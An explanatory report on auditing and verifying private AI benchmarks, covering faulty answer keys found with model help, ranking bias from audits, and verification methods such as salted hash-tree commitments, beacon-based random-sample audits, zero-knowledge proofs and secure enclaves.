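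Lenient items can be common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, describes using Claude to audit 100 random tasks. Tests that barely checked the requested feature were among the most common faults. One set of tests instead required a bug that made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", so a correct program would fail.

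The obvious remedy is to audit some of the items that models pass. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 612 answer keys. These covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve solved. The study withheld the models' answers and each question's group from Claude, which chose its own answer before rating the key.

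The study found faults in 65 of the 107 answer keys for questions that every model had missed. Its final count of 125 flagged questions leaves none among the 60 that every model had solved. With only 60 questions, the true fault rate among solved questions could still be as high as 5%.

The results also show that model agreement can be much weaker evidence of a faulty key than it was on MMLU. On 94 of the 107 missed questions, at least eight models chose the same answer that the key marks wrong. Claude faulted the key in 59 of those cases (63%) and independently chose the models' answer in 45. Claude is also an AI model and may share some of their mistakes. The flagged questions have been released for clinicians to check.

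#### When ranked models help with the audit

The models being ranked can influence which items count, as GPT-5.5 may have done on FrontierMath. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 60% of the items on a 100-item test with 10 wrong answer keys. If reviewers notice a wrong key only when A has given the right answer, they repair 6 of the 10, and A gains 6 points. B gains only 3.6 points if its successes are unrelated to A's, so A ends up 2.4 points ahead.

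In practice, strong models tend to solve the same problems, which reduces the bias. Using models from several developers to look for faults reduces it further, as does hiding the models' answers from the reviewers. The custodian can also publish rankings with and without the disputed items. When *From Small to Large* removed all 125 flagged questions, every model gained 2 to 3 points and the order stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models were no longer tied. Epoch AI reports similar rankings on the corrected FrontierMath.

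Revising a benchmark can greatly change its rankings. Truong and colleagues cite a revision of GSM8K that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. When the best models solve nearly every sound item, faulty items can account for most of the remaining differences between them, so the choice of which items to remove can determine which model ranks first.

### What outsiders cannot check without the text

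An outsider with a pass/fail table can say that item 17 looks suspicious or that it changed between versions, but not whether it has a wrong key, a missing assumption or an unusual subject.

Reading an item can quickly settle whether it is faulty. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first public example problem made no sense as stated. The problem's author confirmed that a formula was wrong, and it has since been fixed. Apparently nobody had reported the fault before, although anyone could have read the problem. Outsiders can't make the same check on the 326 private problems unless the custodian lets an expert read some of them under a secrecy agreement.

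Publishing the models' responses would let outsiders look for items where models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, but it would also reveal the answers to many items, since the responses marked as passes match the key. A custodian could instead replace each distinct answer to an item with an arbitrary letter and publish the letters. Outsiders might then see that nine of the ten strongest models gave answer B to item 17 and that B was marked wrong. They could ask the custodian to check that item without learning what B stands for or whether it is right.

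## Letting outsiders verify a test they cannot read

Even with a full table of item-level results, outsiders can't be sure which files produced it. A custodian can remove some of that doubt, without showing anyone an item, by publishing a commitment with each score. A commitment is a short code that depends on the exact contents of the secret files. It must be hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about the files, and binding, meaning that its author can't later claim it came from different files (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*).

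### Building a commitment

Commitments rely on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A custodian can commit to a whole test in four steps:

1. Draw a secret random value, called a salt, for each file. The files include every question, every answer key, the grading program and the harness settings.
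2. Hash each file together with its salt. The result is the file's leaf.
3. Put the leaves in a fixed order and hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until only one code remains. This code is the root of what computer scientists call a hash tree or Merkle tree.
4. Publish the root with every score.

For a test with two questions and two keys, with H as the hash function, the tree looks like this:

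L1 = H(salt 1, question 1), L2 = H(salt 2, key 1)

L3 = H(salt 3, question 2), L4 = H(salt 4, key 2)

A = H(L1, L2), B = H(L3, L4)

root = H(A, B)

If the custodian changes the second key from 7 to 8, L4 changes, which changes B and then the root. Anyone who compares the roots published with two scores can see that the test changed between them, but not where it changed.

The custodian can later open a single file. To show what the second key was, it hands over the key, salt 4, L3 and A. The recipient computes L4, B and the root, and compares the result with the published root. The recipient learns nothing about the second question, because L3 was computed with a secret salt. The method also works for larger tests such as Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which has 41 private items. Its 41 questions, 41 keys and one grading program would make 83 leaves, and opening one of them would take at most seven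 extra codes, or 224 bytes.

Publishing the leaves as well as the root would let outsiders count how many leaves differ between two versions, provided the custodian keeps the old salts for unchanged files. When Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 items in January 2026, published leaves would have shown that nearly all the files were the same, whereas a changed root would have confirmed only that something was different.

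The salts matter most for short answers. If a custodian hashed the answer to a multiple-choice question without a salt, anyone could hash A, B, C and D and see which code matched. Unsalted numerical answers aren't much safer. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reports software that salts and commits to 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, trying every whole number up to a million would take about two seconds.

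Even when an answer is too complex to guess, a developer could use the unsalted hash as a grader, hashing each answer its model produced until one matched. A 32-byte salt has 2^256 possible values, which makes both attacks infeasible. Each file needs its own salt. If the files shared one, all the keys with answer B would have the same leaf, and opening one file would expose the salt for all the others.

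### What an unchanged root proves

If two scores come with the same root, the custodian committed to the same files both times. Outsiders should save each root when it appears, because a custodian who can edit a score page can also edit the root on it.

At least one withheld evaluation already has a published commitment. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests language models on calculations that hospital physicists make, such as the radiation dose a patient will receive. Public programs generate the 1,200 test items from a secret key. Nusrat published a SHA-256 hash that fixes the items' parameters, and the hashes of the software packages that contain the wording and the grader. The grader is an ordinary program that converts units and checks whether an answer is close enough, so it doesn't depend on another language model. If Nusrat ever releases the key, anyone will be able to recreate the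 test and compare it with the published hash.

MedPhysBench is a small academic project. None of the larger withheld tests behind the scores discussed so far is known to publish anything similar.

A commitment doesn't guarantee that test items are sound. After running the models, Nusrat found that some items on radiation shielding misstated a point in the official report they were based on, or left a point open. The four best models scored between 99.3% and 100% on the calculations. Together they had nine answers marked wrong, four of which matched the official report. Nusrat kept the frozen grading and published the effect of the faults.

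Before freezing the test, Nusrat had compared its code with a second version written separately from the same specification. The two agreed on 60,000 items, but they could both be wrong in the same way because the specification departed from the official report. Similarly, a matching root shows that nothing changed, but the original could still have been wrong.

A root also can't show that the published score came from the committed files, because a custodian could commit to one set of answer keys and grade with another. Ruling this out requires a cryptographic proof or special hardware.

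#### Graders that call an outside model

Many graders send each response to a commercial language model for a verdict. The custodian can commit to the grading prompt and the model's name, but not to the model itself, which runs on its provider's computers. If the provider changes the model, the verdicts may change while the root stays the same. The custodian can avoid this by grading with an open-weight model and adding the model file to the tree.

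The settings need to be in the tree too. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested hash lists on deployed AI agents, which combine a model with prompts, tools and other software. On 120 tasks, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed 33% of the outputs, and inserting an instruction into the template that formats the conversation changed 78%. The hash check passed both times because the list included neither the temperature nor the template.

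The check can also fail when no decision has changed. This happened when Su and colleagues reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning, and when they installed a minor software update. A custodian who fixes a typo will therefore get a new root and may have to explain it. This is a reason to publish a note with each new root, but not to leave files out of the tree.

### Auditing a random sample

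Someone has to read items to find out whether they are sound. Reading a random sample exposes only part of the test, and a commitment can ensure that the custodian doesn't improve the sampled items before they are read.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes such an audit for private benchmarks, with different protocols depending on how far the auditor trusts the owner. If the owner is honest but may have made mistakes, the audit needs no cryptography. The auditor draws item numbers at random, receives those items with their answers, and checks each one.

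A dishonest owner could write better items after learning which numbers the auditor had drawn. When an owner may try this, the protocol also requires the owner to commit to every item and answer before the draw. The auditor then draws the numbers, and the owner opens the corresponding commitments. An item replaced after the draw would not match its commitment.

The owner might still show the auditor a good test but score models with a poor one. Rajore and colleagues therefore call for one commitment that both auditors and model developers can see, together with proof that the evaluation used the same files.

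#### How many items to read

If a share f of the items is faulty, the chance that a random sample of m items contains at least one faulty item is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

If 10% of the items are faulty and an auditor draws 30 at random, the chance of drawing at least one faulty item is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. The formula slightly understates the chance on a small test, because the auditor doesn't draw the same item twice.

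| Share of items that are faulty | At least one in a sample of 30 | At least one in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Rajore and colleagues use the same calculation when they say that 100 sound items in a row support the claim that at least 95% of a test is sound. If the true share were below 95%, the chance of getting 100 sound items in a row would be less than 0.6%.

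Sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If 3 of 285 items are faulty, an auditor has to read 180 of them for a 95% chance of meeting at least one. Sampling also estimates the error rate only roughly. Three faulty items in a sample of 30 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 27%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who notices only half of them is as likely to find one as a perfect auditor checking a test with half as many. If 10% of the items are faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 30 falls from 96% to 79%. This matters for research-level mathematics, where experts who reviewed FrontierMath's problems before release missed many errors.

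If the custodian publishes the leaves, an auditor can also check a sample of the items changed in a revision. In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath items. An auditor could draw 30 of the changed leaves, read the old and new files for each, and judge whether the changes were justified.

#### Who draws the sample

The custodian must not choose which items the auditor checks. A custodian who knows which items are faulty can hand over 30 sound ones, reducing the auditor's chance of finding a fault from 96% to zero. Even if a computer picks the items at random, the custodian can cheat by repeating the draw in private until the sample has no faulty items. If each draw has a 96% chance of including a faulty item, the custodian has a 58% chance of getting at least one faultless sample in 20 draws.

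Letting the auditor draw solves the problem for the auditor, but everyone else has to trust that the draw was fair. As Karamuk and colleagues point out, third parties can't re-check the draw in TRUCE because the auditor supplies the randomness. Their protocol, NoCherry, gives neither party control over the draw.

The method uses a randomness beacon, a network of independent computers that jointly publish a new random number every three seconds. The custodian signs its list of salted item codes and sends it to several independent servers. Each server records the time and accepts the list only if the beacon number that will decide the sample doesn't exist yet. A few seconds later, the number appears and determines which items the custodian must open. Anyone with the servers' signed receipts and the opened items can repeat the calculation.

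The custodian could draw repeatedly here too, because changing the order of the items or the salts produces a new list and therefore a new sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 items, 10 of them faulty, and a sample of 10%. One attempt gives the custodian a 35% chance of escaping detection, and five secret attempts raise it to 88%. To prevent this, the parties agree on a name for the audit in advance, and the servers accept only one list under that name. If the custodian abandons an unfavorable sample, the audit fails.

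The protection depends on at least one of the required servers being honest. The custodian must also have a known identity, since otherwise it could start again under a new one. The protocol cannot verify that the custodian committed to the right set of items, so a custodian could leave its worst items out of the list and still use them for scoring.

In 630 trials with three local servers, the servers that accepted a list always agreed on which beacon number to use. But some servers rejected lists that arrived too late, and an audit needs all the required receipts. In one set of 140 trials with better timing, the list reached every server in 126 trials. Custodians haven't used NoCherry in production yet, but Karamuk and colleagues plan to use it for a video benchmark whose private items belong to several institutions.

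### Proving which files produced the score

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. For a withheld test, the statement could be: "I have files that match the published root, and running the grader in those files on this model's responses gives 33 passes out of 41." The custodian's software turns the calculation into a list of equations and produces a proof that the equations have a solution. An outsider can check the proof by computer without seeing the questions, answer keys or responses.

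*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for proofs that a stated result came from a particular test set and a particular model. Proving which model was used is much harder than proving which test set was used, because it requires proving every step of the model's calculation.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) measured the computing resources needed for such proofs on small models. A zkSNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The proving key in the table is a file that the software needs in memory to produce a proof.

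| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.7 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB |

The nanoGPT proof took 46 minutes to produce and under 3 seconds to check. Each token a language model writes needs a separate proof, so proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days unless several computers worked on it at once. South and colleagues used public test data. They suggest developers could also prove results on a private benchmark identified only by its hash, but they did not test this.

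By 2025, the same kind of proof was possible for much larger models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a newer system takes 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. That is slightly less time than nanoGPT needed, for a model 28,000 times as large, although the hardware may have differed. Another system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters.

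At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer takes about 18 days. FrontierMath allows up to 1,000,000 tokens per item, and proving an answer of that length would take 25 years on one such system. Leading commercial models are also likely to be much larger than 13 billion parameters.

Researchers are looking for methods that require less computation. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's calculation one layer at a time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to the model and to a record of its calculation, then reveal only some positions in that record. Neither method is yet a routine way to verify a published benchmark score.

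#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which program is running inside, using a key that nobody can extract. Outsiders then rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the custodian.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves. The auditor uploads the encrypted test and grading code, and the developer uploads the encrypted model. The enclave decrypts and hashes them without revealing the questions to the developer or the model to the auditor. It runs the evaluation and publishes a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, code and test. If someone changed an answer key before the next run, the test's hash would change.

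The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the enclave's memory. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave was 2.2 times as expensive as the ordinary processor and 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 instead of 48, which is the cost ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU.

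Most of the extra time came from running the model without a GPU. Newer GPUs have their own protected mode, and Rajore and colleagues found that it increased the time per item for Llama2-7B by about 1%, from 0.0530 to 0.0535 seconds. They also tried secure multi-party computation, in which the model's owner and the test's owner calculate the result together by exchanging encrypted data. This took 12.3 seconds per item, about 230 times as long as the unprotected version, and required nearly 200 terabytes of traffic for 5,153 items.

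Enclaves are therefore currently the most practical option, but these measurements come from models that fit on one GPU. Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the protected mode didn't work across several GPUs, which the largest models need. They also cite successful attacks on enclaves. Running the same evaluation on chips from different manufacturers would make results harder to fake, but would also give an attacker more places to steal the test from.

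#### Verifying only the grading

To tell whether the test changed, an outside tracker only needs proof that the committed answer keys and grader gave the published score on a stored file of responses. The proof doesn't have to cover the model's whole calculation. Comparing 41 answers with the keys takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to produce them, so a proof or an ordinary enclave could cover this step with far less computation. Most of that saving disappears if the grader is a language model.

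This wouldn't show that the responses came from the named model, or that the custodian had asked the committed questions. An enclave could help with the second problem by sending the questions to the provider and grading the responses. The provider would still see the questions, as it does now. Neither prototype measured this arrangement.

Proofs and enclaves also can't tell a good answer key from a bad one.

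### Simpler measures

Custodians can become more transparent without any cryptography. A commitment is in the table for comparison.

| Measure | What outsiders learn | Who sees the items | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered versions with reasons | What the custodian says it changed | Nobody new | A little staff time |
| Scores for the same systems on both versions | How far the change moved scores | Providers of any commercial models tested again | Repeated runs |
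| Trusted third-party auditor | The auditor's opinion of the items and changes | The auditor | Expert time |
| Release of retired items | The full items, after the fact | Everyone | Replacement items |
| Commitment with each score | Whether the files changed | Nobody new | Careful record-keeping |

Numbered versions are the easiest way to tell outsiders about a change, but they depend on the custodian reporting every change. A commitment lets outsiders check this. If the root changes but the version number doesn't, they know there was an unannounced change. The custodian can still give a false reason for a change, but an auditor could ask to open the changed files and check the reason against them.

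Overlapping scores are the only measure in the table that gives the size of the shift directly. The custodian has to keep the old version to produce them, but it would need that version anyway to open an old commitment.

A third-party auditor can do more than any of the automatic methods, because a person can read a question and notice that an assumption is missing, but the result is only as reliable as the auditor. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a private benchmark of very hard mathematics, describes a checking procedure that an outside auditor could copy. Two experts each solve every problem without seeing the author's solution, and the problem stays in the benchmark only if both reach the correct answer. The custodian organised this check itself, so outsiders have to trust its report of the result.

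#### Releasing items later

Releasing old items lets anyone check them, but only after a delay. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam for AI models in which organisers keep the tasks secret, developers freeze their models beforehand, and everything becomes public afterwards. It argues that permanently private evaluations lose the openness that lets others audit and reuse the results. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a similar scheme in which new secret items continually replace those that have become public.

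Delayed release works much better with a commitment. Otherwise, a custodian could correct the items just before releasing them, and readers would see a sound test that no model had taken. A custodian who made a commitment releases the salts with the items, so anyone can check that the items match the root published with the old scores. If the custodian also releases the stored responses, readers can regrade them to see whether the original scores were right.

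Released items have to be replaced, and the work this takes varies by test. MedPhysBench can generate a new set of items from a new secret key with almost no effort. A FrontierMath problem takes experts considerable work to write and review, and releasing a fifth of the 285 private base problems each year would mean writing 57 new ones annually. The replacements would also change the test, so the custodian would need to score some of the same models on both the old and new versions to keep results comparable over time.

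### The case against disclosure

Custodians' main objection is that any disclosure may help developers train for the test. *Riemann-Bench* takes the strict view that even indirect exposure compromises a benchmark. It keeps all its problems private and has developers submit their models to a controlled evaluation service.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that some test sets contain dangerous information, for example about cyberattacks. They also argue that evaluators may need to hide their methods and metrics, since a developer who knows them can prepare for the evaluation. In their view, arrangements for outside evaluation usually protect the developer's secrets and neglect the evaluator's.

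These objections apply much more to some measures than to others. A salted commitment reveals nothing about an item's contents. Publishing the leaves reveals how many files changed, which is of little use to a developer. A changelog can reveal more. An entry such as "Corrected a sign error in the answer to item 17" helps a developer that has seen the question and stored its model's answer. Writing "Corrected one answer key" instead avoids giving that help and still gives outsiders nearly as much information about the test.

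Audits are riskier because someone new sees real items. If a sample of 30 items became public, FrontierMath's base set would lose about a tenth of its private problems, but Tier 4 would lose nearly three quarters. A custodian of a small test will therefore want the auditor to keep the sample secret. The public then cannot judge the items, and public judgment was part of NoCherry's appeal. Releasing retired items creates a similar risk for any live items that resemble them, and it may never be acceptable for a test about weapons.

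Cost is a weak objection to commitments and version notes, but a stronger one to repeated runs and audits of difficult items. An expert who needs one working day per problem would take six weeks to check 30. Proofs of a large model's full calculation are too expensive for any custodian today. Proofs or enclaves that cover only the grading might be affordable, but they would need new software.

Contracts can block measures that the custodian would otherwise accept. Epoch AI needs permission to share the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owns, which could prevent an outside audit or a release of retired problems. The restriction, as Epoch AI describes it, shouldn't prevent publishing a root, since a root contains no questions or answers. For future tests, custodians could write the auditor's access and a release date into the contract before anyone pays for the items.
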